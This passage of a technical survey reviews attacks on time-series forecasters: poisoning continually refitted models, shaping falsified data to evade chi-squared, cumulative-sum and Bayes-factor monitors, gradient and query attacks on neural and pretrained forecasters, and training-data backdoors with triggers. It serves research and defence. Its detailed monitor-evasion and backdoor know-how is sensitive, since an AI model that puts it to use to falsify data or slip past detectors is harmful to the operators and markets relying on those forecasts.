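Zhang and colleagues' formulation of attacks on continually updated learners is the natural starting point for this case. At each step, the state is the learner's current model and the data point that has just arrived. The attacker alters the point, the learner updates its model, and a new point arrives. The attacker uses model predictive control to minimize a sum over time of the size of each change and the model's distance from what the attacker wants, with later steps discounted. Zhang and colleagues also prove that not knowing the data's distribution raises this sum by at most an amount proportional to the error in the attacker's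 estimate of the distribution. At their discount factor of 0.99, however, the bound guarantees nothing unless the error is below about 0.01. More importantly for forecasting, they assume that the points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas consecutive rows of a Hankel table share most of their values. For an autoregressive forecaster, the state would have to contain the whole window.

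*Attacks on Online Learners* gives exact results for a linear learner that updates continually, again assuming independent inputs and an attacker who changes only the values to predict. When each update uses a very large batch, the learned model settles a fraction 1 / (1 + c) of the way to the attacker's target, where c is the relative penalty on the changes. With c = 1, it settles halfway. The paper also reports that a greedy attacker gets further when batches are small, moving a learner that updates after every point 75% of the way with the same c. Greedy attacks did poorly in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but this attacker first uses simulation to tune the weight on the next step's loss, which partly makes up for looking only one step ahead.

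*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models a game between a learner and an attacker who can change both the predictors and the values to predict, with a fixed budget per attack. It shows that, with a check between successive tasks, learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. However, the data for each task arrive as a separate set, rather than as overlapping examples from one series. A botnet that adds visits every day would also exceed the limit on the number of attacks.

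An attacker can compute the best attack exactly on an autoregressive forecaster with fixed weights, and can search for a good attack on one that fits its weights once to a known series. None of these works computes the best step-by-step attack on an autoregressive model that refits as new values arrive, and Russo lists poisoning during operation among the open problems. An attacker could try model predictive control on a simulated copy of the forecaster. With few lags and a window of 100 values, each plan would take a modest amount of computation, but it would not be guaranteed to be close to the best.

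## How the risk of detection limits the attacker

Every attacker so far has faced a limit on the size of the changes, either a cap or an effort penalty. This limit can represent how much the attacker can afford to change or how much change would go unnoticed, and these amounts can differ. For example, the cost of running a paper mill's heaters depends on the price of electricity, while the chance that anyone notices the extra demand depends on how much demand normally varies from day to day.

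### Checking the residuals

The simplest check for tampering uses figures the forecaster already has. Each residual is the observed value minus its forecast. If the model matches the environment and nobody interferes, the residuals are just noise. They average zero, have the noise's standard deviation σ and show no pattern from one day to the next.

The chi-squared test squares each residual, divides it by σ² and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) sets the threshold from the average time the operator wants between false alarms. For a single series and one false alarm per 100 days, the threshold is 6.63, so any residual larger than 2.58σ in magnitude raises an alarm. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no threshold rules out false alarms. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) give the exact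 relation between the threshold and the false-alarm rate in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*.

That relation assumes a correct model. In the small environment of the three-step example, the forecaster's slightly wrong rule puts its forecasts about 0.1 too high. The residuals average −0.1, which is one standard deviation of the noise below zero, so a test meant to give false alarms on 1% of days gives them on about 6%. The error also makes an attack harder to detect. A steady upward push of 0.125 raises both the series and the forecast to 2.25 and brings the average residual to zero. The residuals then look more like those of a correct model than they did before the attack, although someone who compared them with older residuals could see that their average had moved.

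Hashemi and colleagues describe two ways an attacker who can read and overwrite every sensor can evade a chi-squared test. A zero-alarm attack keeps every residual within the threshold, but an operator used to occasional false alarms may notice that they have stopped. A hidden attack triggers alarms at the usual rate. Because the test ignores how far a residual exceeds the threshold, the few residuals that exceed it can be as large as the attacker likes. The mill cannot carry out either attack exactly, because it has to choose each change before it knows that day's noise.

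Checking residuals one at a time also ignores persistence. Suppose an attacker raises every day's value by half a standard deviation. With the threshold above, alarms occur on about 2% of days instead of 1%, which is hard to notice. After 50 days, though, the average residual is about 0.5σ, and chance alone would rarely take it beyond 0.3σ. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the daily statistics, subtracting a fixed allowance each day and resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reports that, at false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the upper limit on the error an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm is at least twice as high under the chi-squared test as under the cumulative-sum test.

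### When the smaller change is easier to see

A false report also changes later residuals, because it becomes an input to later forecasts. In the weekly example, with weights of 0.5 and −0.6, overstating Tuesday's value by 1 raises Tuesday's residual by 1, lowers Wednesday's by 0.5 and raises Thursday's by 0.6.

The trace is different if the attacker keeps the reports high. In *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) work out how a sudden shift in the level of a series affects the residuals. In an AR(1) model with weight θ, the first residual moves by the full amount of the shift and every later one by only 1 − θ times as much, because the later forecasts are based on shifted values. They propose searching a moving window of recent residuals for this pattern. A longer window finds smaller shifts but needs a higher threshold,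 which delays the response to large ones.

Suppose θ is 0.9 and the attacker can falsify the last ten values. The next forecast depends only on the last of them, so overstating that one by 1 raises the forecast by 0.9 whatever happens to the other nine. Here are three ways to do it:

| Falsified values | Sum of squared changes to the values | Sum of squared changes to the residuals |
|---|---|---|
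| Last value raised by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten raised by 1 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Raised by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 3.85 | 0.22 |

The gradual rise takes almost four times as much falsification as the single change but disturbs the residuals less than a quarter as much. No other choice of ten changes disturbs them by less than about 0.216. An attacker who minimised the size of the changes would pick the top row and be much easier to catch.

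### Effort as a price on being noticed

When a state attack targets a correct model, its full size appears in the residuals. Changing the real value by u adds u to that day's residual and nothing to later ones, because later forecasts start from the value that actually occurred.

To see how well the best possible test could do, compare how likely each new value is with and without the attack. Given the past, the next value is normally distributed with variance σ², around some mean m without the attack and around m + u with it. At an observed value x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities is

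(2u(x − m) − u²) / (2σ²)

During the attack x − m averages u, so the logarithm averages u²/(2σ²). Adding up all the steps gives

D = (u₀² + u₁² + u₂² + …) / (2σ²)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacked and clean series, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the changes depend on the observed values, as in the LQR policy, D is the average of this expression.

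*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for nonlinear systems in continuous time. It shows that an attacker who is penalized for divergence faces a control problem with a quadratic penalty on the changes. The effort term of Chen and Zhu, λ times the sum of squared changes, therefore equals 2λσ²D. Chen and Zhu's attacker can use the same formulas to limit either its electricity costs or its risk of detection, changing only λ.

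The divergence D also limits how well any test can detect the attack. Patil and colleagues use two known results to show that the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks add up to at least 1 − √(D/2), and also to at least half of e⁻ᴰ. Guessing without looking at the data gives a sum of 1. They warn that D may be a poor guide for short series. For a fixed list of changes and normal noise, the best test's sum is exactly the probability that a normal variable falls more than √(D/2) standard deviations from its mean.

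In the three-step example, the LQR attacker's changes were −0.73 and −0.76. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in Chen and Zhu's experiment, each change exceeds seven standard deviations. The divergence is about 55, and the best test's false-alarm and missed-detection rates add up to roughly one in seven million. Even with the forecaster's slightly wrong model, the residuals would be about −0.63 and −0.68, giving chi-squared values of 40 and 47, well above the threshold of 6.63.

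To make the error rates add up to about 0.6, an attacker would have to hold D to 0.5, which limits the combined size of the two changes to 0.1. The best attack within this limit moves the forecasts from 1.50 and 1.80 to 1.46 and 1.74, while the original attack reached 1.06 and 1.13 against a target of 1. This attack corresponds to an effort weight of about 6.6 instead of 0.1. The original changes would be this hard to detect only if the noise were about ten times larger. Longer attacks require smaller changes at each step. With D at 0.5 over 100 steps, each change can be only a tenth of a standard deviation.

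Chen and Zhu's attack on US growth data is no harder to detect. In the trial they plot, the planned attack changes quarterly growth by 0.059 at one step, and the greedy attack changes it by 0.072. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.013, depending on the state of the economy, so the planned change is 4.5 to 9.5 standard deviations. Their experiments measure what an attacker can do when nobody checks the residuals.

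A forecaster does not know the attack in advance, so real tests do worse than the best one. That does not make larger attacks safe, but the divergence is useful to an attacker because the limit it sets on detection holds for any test the forecaster runs. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) prove this for controlled systems in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, and show that an attack with zero divergence also does no damage. In a state attack on an observed series, this is because D is zero only if every change is zero.

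Bai and colleagues also note that an attack can show up in residuals that correlate with each other or have the wrong distribution. For a broad class of systems, their best attack adds independent random changes, which keep the residuals uncorrelated and only make them more variable. At a divergence of 0.1 per step, a steady push of 0.45σ raises the average squared residual by 20%, while random changes raise it by 77%. The formula for D overstates the risk of detection for random changes because the forecaster cannot see the attacker's random draws and so cannot separate them from noise. Random changes suit an attacker who only wants the forecasts to be wrong, but they do not help one with a target because they push the forecast in no particular direction.

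Defenders can use the same measure. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) adjust how strongly an estimator responds to each new reading, so that the least detectable attack that does a given amount of harm has a higher divergence.

### Changing a decision without setting off the monitor

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, argues that limiting the size of the changes is often the wrong way to model an attacker's caution, because even slight changes can look like a break in the series if they all go in the same direction. The attackers in Alfeld and colleagues and in Chen and Zhu try to produce particular forecast values, while Naveiro's tries to cause a particular decision. The victim picks the action with the highest expected payoff under its forecasts, and the attacker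 looks for false data that make a bad action look best.

The victim uses a Bayesian dynamic model, which produces a probability distribution for future values and updates after every observation. A false value therefore changes the model as well as its inputs, as it does when a forecaster refits.

The victim also runs a monitor. For each new value, it divides the probability that the current model gave to that value by the probability under an alternative model. This ratio, the Bayes factor Hₜ, is small when the current model predicted badly. The monitor then computes

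Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

and raises an alarm if Vₜ falls below a threshold. V is the lowest product of Bayes factors over any run of recent values, so it responds both to a single wild value and to a string of mildly unlikely ones. One factor of 0.8 means little, but ten in a row bring V down to 0.11.

Naveiro's attacker must make the victim's best decision the one the attacker wants, while keeping the lowest V during the attack as high as possible. Naveiro cannot compute the exact solution, so he uses simulated annealing, which tries random variations on an attack and keeps improvements. It sometimes accepts a worse variation to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

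In his first case, an advertising company forecasts visits to a web page. At step 500 it must decide whether to pay 100 for an advertisement that will appear at step 550 and earn 0.95 per visitor. Buying it makes sense only if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. With honest data the forecast is about 80, and the advertisement would lose about 24. An insider adds a few fake visits between steps 480 and 500. The forecast rises above 105 and the company buys the advertisement, while V stays close to what it would have been. A small addition is probably enough because the model extends the recent trend, so a slight rise over 20 steps grows over the next 50.

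In the second case, a supermarket decides on day 70 how many units of a product to stock for the weekend of days 75 to 77. With the true sales figures, it would order 136. The attacker can falsify the sales of the previous three weeks and wants to reduce the order to 116 or fewer. The paper calls this a cut of at least 20%, but it is about 15%, so Naveiro probably meant 20 units. He computed two attacks that both brought the order down to 116. The attack that minimised the size of the changes set off the monitor, but the one designed to evade the monitor did not.

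The successful attack lowered sales gradually over three successive weekends, so the model adapted to weaker demand without ever receiving a very unlikely value. The gradual rise in the AR(1) table works for the same reason, so the result does not depend on this particular monitor or on Bayesian models. Later work on deep state-space forecasters also requires the attacker to stay within a detector's limits.

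The evidence covers only two cases, each with one victim model. Naveiro judges whether an attack escapes the monitor by comparing plots of V, and gives no numerical threshold. His attacker knows the model, the payoffs and all the data, and chooses every change at once. He lists attackers with limited knowledge and step-by-step attacks as subjects for further work.

How strictly a company can set such a monitor depends on how often genuine events set it off. Naveiro's advertising case uses a model from *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016), which studied visits to the Fox News website. The data include a jump in traffic to the entertainment pages on the morning after the Grammy awards. Chen and colleagues want a monitor to flag unusual traffic because advertisers can profit from it, for instance by promoting concert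 tickets. An alarm is therefore not proof of tampering, and a company that gets many alarms from genuine events has a reason to loosen the threshold, which lets an attacker change the data more without being detected.

### When the victim sees only part of the system

In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) include detectability in the attacker's objective. The victim steers a system whose state it cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle whose position it knows only from noisy readings. It estimates the state with a Kalman-Bucy filter, which combines the readings with the known rules of motion, and uses that estimate to choose controls that keep a quadratic cost low. The attacker can push the real state, bias the readings, or do both, and the victim does not suspect an attack.

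Without an attack, the differences between the actual readings and the predicted ones are pure noise, like a forecaster's residuals. An attack adds a drift to them. The drift has two parts: the bias in the readings, and the effect of the error that the attack has introduced into the victim's estimate. Zhou and Hu measure detectability by the average log-likelihood ratio of these differences. For a single reading, this is half the total over time of the squared drift divided by the variance of the reading noise, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. The attacker minimises

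detectability − λ × the victim's cost + a quadratic penalty on pushing the state

Here λ is the weight on damage, not on effort as in Chen and Zhu's formula.

Zhou and Hu solve the problem for an attack fixed in advance and for one that adapts to the readings. In both, the best push is a linear function of the expected or estimated state, with coefficients from Riccati equations, the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion for Pₜ. In the adaptive attack, the push responds to the readings but the bias follows a schedule set beforehand. If the bias also adapted, the attacker would be choosing it from readings that the bias had already distorted, and the usual method of separating estimation from control would fail. Zhou and Hu guarantee a solution only over a short enough period, which can shrink as the weight on damage grows. This limit probably has the same cause as the problem with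 repulsive attacks, where too small a penalty on effort makes the best change infinite.

Their first simulation has a one-dimensional state that drifts back towards zero, and the victim tries to keep it there. As λ rises, the attack visibly shifts the real state while the victim's estimate hardly moves. The computed attacks raised the victim's cost more than random and sinusoidal interference did, and were harder to detect. The adaptive attack did more damage than the fixed one. They also simulated repeated rounds in which the victim learned the previous attack exactly and adjusted to it, and the attacker then computed a new one. The attacks and the victim's cost both grew from round to round.

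An attacker in this setting can avoid leaving any trace in the residuals by pushing the real state and biasing the readings by exactly the opposite amount. According to Zhou and Hu, biasing the readings alone always leaves a trace, but pushing the state alone can go unnoticed if the readings do not cover the part that moved. They add that a chi-squared test on very finely sampled readings measures only the variance and misses the drift. This weakness matters less for a daily forecast, where each residual covers a whole day's change.

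An attacker cannot move a forecast if the false reports undo every change to the real process, because the forecaster then receives the clean series and makes the same forecasts as before. For example, a mill could raise its real consumption and tamper with its meter to hide the increase. The utility's forecast would then be wrong, but it would not rise. To raise it, the mill would have to report values that differ from the clean series, and those values also enter the residuals.

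Zhou and Hu's measure also assumes a defender who knows which attack to look for. A defender would have to estimate the attack from the same data being tested, and Zhou and Hu leave attacks against that kind of test to future work.

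## Whether neural forecasters can be steered in the same way

The exact attacks of Alfeld and colleagues and of Chen and Zhu depend on a linear forecaster, in which a given change to an observed value always moves the forecasts by the same amount. In the weekly example, raising Tuesday's value by 1 raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.5 whether the true value is 2 or 200, so the attacker can work out the effect of any change before seeing the data.

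In a neural forecaster, the effect of changing an input depends on the current input values. For example, suppose a toy forecaster predicts 2 tanh(x/2) from the latest value x, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the forecast by 0.92, raising it from 2 to 3 lifts it by 0.29, and raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it by 0.05. Changes that work at one time may therefore do almost nothing later, so the attacker has to recompute them. The attacker's loss is also no longer bowl-shaped, so a search can stop short of the best attack.

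### Searching by gradient

For any given input, software can still calculate how much each forecast would change per unit of change in each input value. These slopes form a matrix like M in the one-time attack, but the matrix is accurate only close to the current values. Gradient attacks use the slopes to choose how to change the input.

The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step and changes every input by the full permitted amount in whichever direction helps the attacker. On a linear forecaster with a cap on each day's change, this moves a single forecast as far as the cap allows. In the weekly example with a cap of 1, it adds 1 to Monday and subtracts 1 from Tuesday, the same attack that brought Friday's forecast to −0.055. On a neural forecaster, the slopes change as the inputs change, so researchers usually prefer projected gradient descent, which recalculates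 the slopes after every small step.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to recurrent networks, which process a series one value at a time and carry an internal summary forward. At each step the forecaster outputs a mean and a standard deviation, draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back as the next input. The forecast is the average of many such paths. For a linear model this average is the ordinary recursive forecast, but for a network it generally is not, and no formula gives its slope with respect to the observed values.

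The researchers compared two ways to estimate that slope. The first weights each sampled path by how much more likely a change in the inputs would make it, which gives noisy estimates. The second writes each draw as the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal number. With those random numbers held fixed, each path is a smooth function of the inputs, and the attacker averages the slopes of the paths. The second method worked better in tests on share trading and electricity consumption. The attacker minimises the size of the changes plus a weight times the forecast's distance from the target. The soft limit of Alfeld and colleagues has the same form but puts the weight on the size of the changes.

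*Fre-CW* compares the forecast with the target step by step and adds a comparison of their frequency spectra, which describe each series as a mixture of slow and fast waves. The tests covered six datasets and two forecasters, a transformer called PatchTST and a linear model called DLinear, each forecasting 96 steps ahead. With every change capped at 0.25 on the normalised scale, the attack cut the average distance to the target by 19% to 60% for PatchTST and by 22% to 46% for DLinear.

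These reductions are weak evidence of harmful steering, because the target was the true future plus 10% of its size. On one dataset, PatchTST's forecast before the attack was 0.420 from the target and 0.405 from the truth. Most of the gap to the target was therefore ordinary forecast error, and closing it could give the victim a better forecast. When the attacker only wanted to make PatchTST wrong, projected gradient descent beat *Fre-CW* on one of the two datasets tested, although the paper describes *Fre-CW* as stronger throughout.

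The DLinear results show how close each search came to the best possible attack, because that attack can be computed for a linear forecaster. Bringing the forecast as close as possible to a target, with a cap on the change to each value, is a quadratic program of the kind Alfeld and colleagues solved. On the same dataset, the mean squared distance to the target was 0.279 after projected gradient descent and 0.254 after *Fre-CW*. Projected gradient descent therefore stopped short of the best attack. A quadratic-program solver would have done at least as well as *Fre-CW*, so an attacker has no reason to use either method on a linear forecaster.

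### A neural forecaster that can become linear

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) study Spacetime, a neural forecaster built from state-space layers. At each step, a state-space layer multiplies a column of numbers by a fixed matrix and adds the new input, much as the forecast matrix C moves the column of recent values forward. Spacetime's encoder processes the history and has small nonlinear networks between its layers. The decoder then forecasts recursively, predicting its own next input at each step.

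Anand and Pappas prove that the decoder alone can reproduce the Kalman predictor, which is optimal for a stationary autoregressive series observed with measurement noise, if the decoder's nonlinear parts pass their inputs through unchanged. The Kalman predictor multiplies its state estimate by the environment matrix A, then adds a fixed column L times the latest prediction error. If c is the row that picks the observed value out of the state, the new estimate equals (A − Lc) times the old one plus L times the new observation.

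That is a state-space layer. The rest of the proof shows that it fits the matrix layout Spacetime uses if suitable inputs could drive the state to any value. The theorem requires a stationary series, but the weights in the numerical example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2) sum to 1, so that series is not stationary. This mistake does not affect the proof.

The theorem describes what the model can represent, but training may produce a different predictor. If a Spacetime model did learn the optimal predictor, it would be a linear forecaster, so the one-time attack would work on it exactly.

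### What makes its forecasts easy to move

For their error bounds, Anand and Pappas again leave out the nonlinear parts and use one encoder layer and one decoder layer, so the forecasts are a matrix H times the inputs. If the combined size of the changes to the inputs is at most 1, they can move the forecasts by at most H's largest singular value, and the matching singular vector gives the changes that reach this maximum.

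For the weekly example's matrix, that value is 0.92. The attacker reaches it by lowering Monday by 0.64 and raising Tuesday by 0.77, or by raising Monday and lowering Tuesday by the same amounts. This calculation is routine for inputs of any length, unlike the one for a repulsive attack with a cap on each day's change.

The bounds use the largest total effect of any single input, which here is Tuesday's. Raising Tuesday by 1 changes the three forecasts by a total of 1.325, ignoring signs, so the worst case lies between 1.325/√3 ≈ 0.77 and 1.325 × √2 ≈ 1.87. Anyone who knows H can compute the exact value, 0.92, so the bounds are useful mainly for tracing the weakness to parts of the model.

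Let E be the encoder's matrix, G the decoder's matrix while it processes the history, and F the decoder's matrix while it runs on its own predictions. A value that is m steps old affects the forecasts through terms containing Fⁱ, Gᵃ and Eᵇ, where a + b = m and i counts the steps ahead, starting from 0. If E or G has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, the possible damage can grow exponentially with the length of the history. If F has such an eigenvalue, the damage can grow exponentially with the forecast horizon. The stationarity condition from the autoregressive model therefore applies to each matrix separately. The size of the decoder's state also appears in a bound, but raising it from 2 to 6 in a test increased the error under attack only from 4.04 to 4.11.

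To check the other two effects, Anand and Pappas trained linear versions of the model on a noisy sine wave. The error under attack rose with both the length of the history and the horizon, as predicted. But the eigenvalues they report don't fit the explanation. When the history length varied, E's largest eigenvalue was 0.87 to 0.93 and F's was 1.09 to 1.16. When the horizon varied, E's was 1.04 to 1.06 and F's was almost exactly 1. Swapping the two sets of figures would make both experiments match the theory, so they are probably switched in the text.

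### Attacks that stop short of the alarm

Anand and Pappas limit their attacker with an alarm threshold instead of a cap on the changes, which can permit larger attacks. Some state-space layers produce no output for certain growing input patterns, even while the internal state builds up. For one encoder they trained, such a pattern would grow by a factor of 1.39 at each step.

In their main test, the model forecasts one customer's hourly electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. One of the two alarms uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data, and goes off when it rebuilds the data poorly. The other goes off when the forecasts are too far from the actual values. The attacker knows the forecaster and the threshold, follows the gradient towards a larger error and stops just before the alarm goes off.

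The defence is adversarial training. Anand and Pappas train the forecaster on clean data, compute attacks against it, and continue training on the attacked inputs paired with the true future values. They compare training against each alarm with the ordinary version, in which a cap limits the attack:

| Limit on the attacker | Error without attack | Size of attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
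|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.4 | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Cap on the changes | 46.4 | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.2 | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |

The paper reports up to 10% lower error under attack, but this is error per unit of attack (0.35 against 0.39 for ordinary adversarial training). The table has no undefended model under attack. The absolute error was higher with the autoencoder alarm because that alarm let through a larger attack. An attack of size 634, spread evenly over the 84 input hours, is about 69 per hour, which is more than the model's usual error.

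The forecast-error alarm almost entirely determines how much damage the attack can do. Its threshold of 400 on the combined error over 12 hours keeps the average error below 400/√12, or about 115, and the attack reached 108. However, the forecaster can calculate the error only after the 12 hours have passed.

On three other datasets, Anand and Pappas do report results for a model without adversarial training. Adversarial training cut the error under attack by 5% for San Francisco traffic, 16% for a river's flow and 3% for US births. On the river data, it also cut the error without any attack, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack added 2.75 to the error of the adversarially trained model and only 1.44 to that of the other, so the improvement there came from better ordinary forecasting.

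### An attack that needs no model

If a linear forecaster has no constant, multiplying every input by 1.1 multiplies every forecast by 1.1, whatever the weights are. Anand and Pappas assume that Spacetime behaves roughly like this for small changes, and build an attack that never consults the model. Let ‖y‖ be the size of the true future values, γ the ratio of the forecast's size to the input's, δ the alarm threshold and s a safety margin. If the forecast has the same shape as the truth, the attacker scales the input up to a size of

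(‖y‖ + δ − s) / γ

and the forecast is then too large by just less than the alarm allows. With a minus sign in front of δ − s, it is too small by the same amount. The full formula corrects for a forecast whose shape differs from the truth.

This attack caused 1.4 times as much error as projected gradient descent on the river data, 2.4 times as much on births and 3.8 times as much on traffic. However, projected gradient descent was a weak baseline. It raised the error on births only from 379.1 to 379.5, and on the river data it reduced the error. The scaling attack also uses the true future values, which an attacker working in real time would have to replace with their own forecasts. Anand and Pappas leave steering towards specific forecast values to future work, although scaling already lets an attacker choose whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

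### Pretrained models

Some forecasters now arrive already trained on large collections of series and forecast a new one without any fitting. An attacker who can obtain the same model has white-box access to every forecaster using it. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested six of these models on eight datasets, usually with 128 past values as input. Where possible, the researchers used gradients. They also tried a query attack, which adds a small change, keeps it if the forecast gets worse and otherwise tries the opposite change. The table shows the lowest and highest increase in forecast error across the eight datasets:

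| Model | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |
| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| Chronos | not tested | 5% to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 52% to 250% |

The paper's statement that errors rose up to 50-fold holds only for TimesFM. TimeMoE looks robust to gradient attacks, but the query attack, which doesn't use gradients, did more damage to it on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, which probably makes its gradients a poor guide for an attacker. A forecaster who tested only gradient attacks would overrate TimeMoE's safety.

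The changes were also not always small. The figures are averages over several limits on the size of the changes, and the loosest limit let the attacker alter every input by as much as the variance of the series. For a series with a variance of 1, that is one standard deviation at every step.

The targeted attacks are closer to those of Alfeld and colleagues, and they don't require knowledge of the future. The attacker takes the model's forecast and tries to make the model produce a scaled, flipped or drifting version of it, or one with a few steps shifted. Targets that changed the overall shape were easier to reach than local shifts. The researchers suggest that the models lack strong constraints on the forecast as a whole. Linear forecasters behave similarly, since shifting the forecast for one date usually moves the others.

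As in the linear case, the most recent inputs had the most influence, and beyond a certain budget, larger changes brought the forecast no closer to the target. Longer histories made the models more accurate but easier to attack. When the attacker could change half of the inputs, extending the history from 128 to 512 values raised the error under gradient attack more than sevenfold, though the attacker could then alter 256 values instead of 64.

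### Attacking a stream of forecasts

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, consider an attacker who sees only recent data and must act as readings arrive. Their forecaster is a small convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead and gives an interval that should contain the next value. The attacker alters the inputs only when this interval is among the widest in recent history, which happens at fewer than 10% of steps.

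On the steps the attack selected for their wide intervals, the error was up to 2.42 times as high as under an attack that ignored the interval when choosing steps. The paper describes wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, but they normally mean that a model is unsure. The selected steps are therefore probably hard to predict even without an attack, and many of them fall at peaks in demand. The paper doesn't report the clean error on the same steps, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the damage came from the attack.

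When the interval is narrow, the forecaster in *INTARG* receives clean inputs, so a reading that was false in one forecast can be correct in the next. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that most attacks on neural forecasters have this flaw. Researchers compute a separate attack for each input window, so a moment that appears in many overlapping windows is changed differently in each. Nobody falsifying a real series could do that, because each moment has one recorded value.

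In the weekly example, suppose the forecaster predicts one day ahead every evening, and the attacker may change each day's figure by up to 1 and wants every forecast to be high. Tuesday's value has a weight of 0.5 on Tuesday evening, so the attacker raises it, but a weight of −0.6 on Wednesday evening, so the attacker then lowers it. Changing the same value differently for each forecast raises every forecast by 1.1. If the attacker must keep to a single false figure per day, the average rise over a long period is at most about 0.1, achieved by understating every day. An attacker who doesn't care about the direction can still move each forecast by 1.1 with a single false figure per day, by overstating and understating on alternate days, which moves the forecasts up one day and down the next.

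Su and colleagues therefore compute one change per moment. They add up the gradients from every window that contains the moment and move its value by at most 10% in the direction that raises the total error. They tested four neural forecasters on three datasets, with 96 past values as input and 96 steps to predict. Their method raised the average squared error by 9.5% to 25.7%, while projected gradient descent with consistent changes raised it by 1.9% to 5.4%. They made projected gradient descent consistent by picking one of its conflicting changes at random for each moment, which removes much of its effect. The 25.7% figure is also due in large part to one model, whose error rose by 56%.

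These increases are much smaller than those for the pretrained models, although the limits on the changes also differ. The attack still uses future values that a live attacker lacks, because the windows containing a given moment extend past it and the loss compares each forecast with the true values that followed. Chen and Zhu's LQR policy doesn't need future values, but it works only against a linear forecaster.

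The objection applies to papers that average the effects of separate attacks on overlapping windows and present the result as the damage to a running system, but not to an attack on a single forecast, like the company owner's.

### Backdoors planted in training data

A backdoor is planted during training and leaves ordinary forecasts almost unchanged unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the inputs. A linear model can't have one, because a pattern added to its inputs shifts the forecasts by the same amount whatever the other values are. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is an outside firm hired to train the victim's neural forecaster. The firm alters some of the training examples and trains the model to forecast a chosen shape, such as a hump, after a short trigger in related series. Across 42 combinations of model and dataset, the forecasts'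 average distance from the chosen shape was 0.288, against 0.673 for an earlier attack called BackTime and about 0.72 for a model with no backdoor. Error on clean data rose by only 0.7%. The attack still worked on forecasts of 720 steps, and two anomaly detectors flagged the triggered inputs about as often as clean ones. Removing inactive parts of the network and retraining it on half of the clean data eliminated 96% and 98% of the effect on two datasets, but only 68% and 54% when 5% of the data was used. The attacker must also write the trigger into the live inputs.

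Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, study an attacker who can alter the training data but doesn't run the training or know which model the victim will use. The attacker designs the trigger on a substitute model and plants it at 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. The trigger also encodes a delay, so the false pattern can start later in the forecast, at a different time in each series. For example, a traffic forecast could show a false jam on a highway's detours in half an hour and on the highway itself in an hour. On weather data, the average distance to the planted pattern was 3.48, against 23.22 for BackTime. BackTime was a weak baseline in this test, which gave each series its own random delay, and even random triggers did better, with a distance of 13.42. The gains on the other four datasets were smaller. On one traffic dataset the distance was 17.2,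 against 22.0 for BackTime and 18.6 for a simple method that copies real data that came before a similar pattern. All of these forecasts covered only 12 steps, and this attacker too has to insert the trigger into the live data.

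## What the attacks could do in finance, energy and demand planning

A false forecast does damage only when someone acts on it. A grid operator uses forecasts to decide which power stations to run, a factory to decide when to buy electricity, and an investor to decide what to pay for a company. The attacker does not necessarily gain what the victim loses, and also has to pay for the changes and risk a penalty. The best evidence comes from energy, where several simulations estimate how false values affect costs. In one documented energy case, according to the US regulator, a paper mill inflated the forecast that set its own payments.

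### False weather data and the power grid

Grid operators forecast the load, or total electricity demand, a day ahead. Two studies in 2019 tested how an attacker could distort such forecasts. Both altered the weather inputs to neural forecasters but not the past load values, so they show little about autoregressive models.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss load from 2015 to 2017. The inputs were past load, calendar data and temperature forecasts for several cities. Their attacker changes only the temperatures, because an operator can guard its own records but has to get weather forecasts from an outside service.

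The attacker doesn't know the networks' weights. In one version, they train a substitute network on historical data and use it to compute the changes. In the other, they query the real forecaster, raising and lowering each temperature slightly to see how the forecast changes. The substitute was trained on the same data as the victim's network, so the first version's results are probably better than a real attacker would get.

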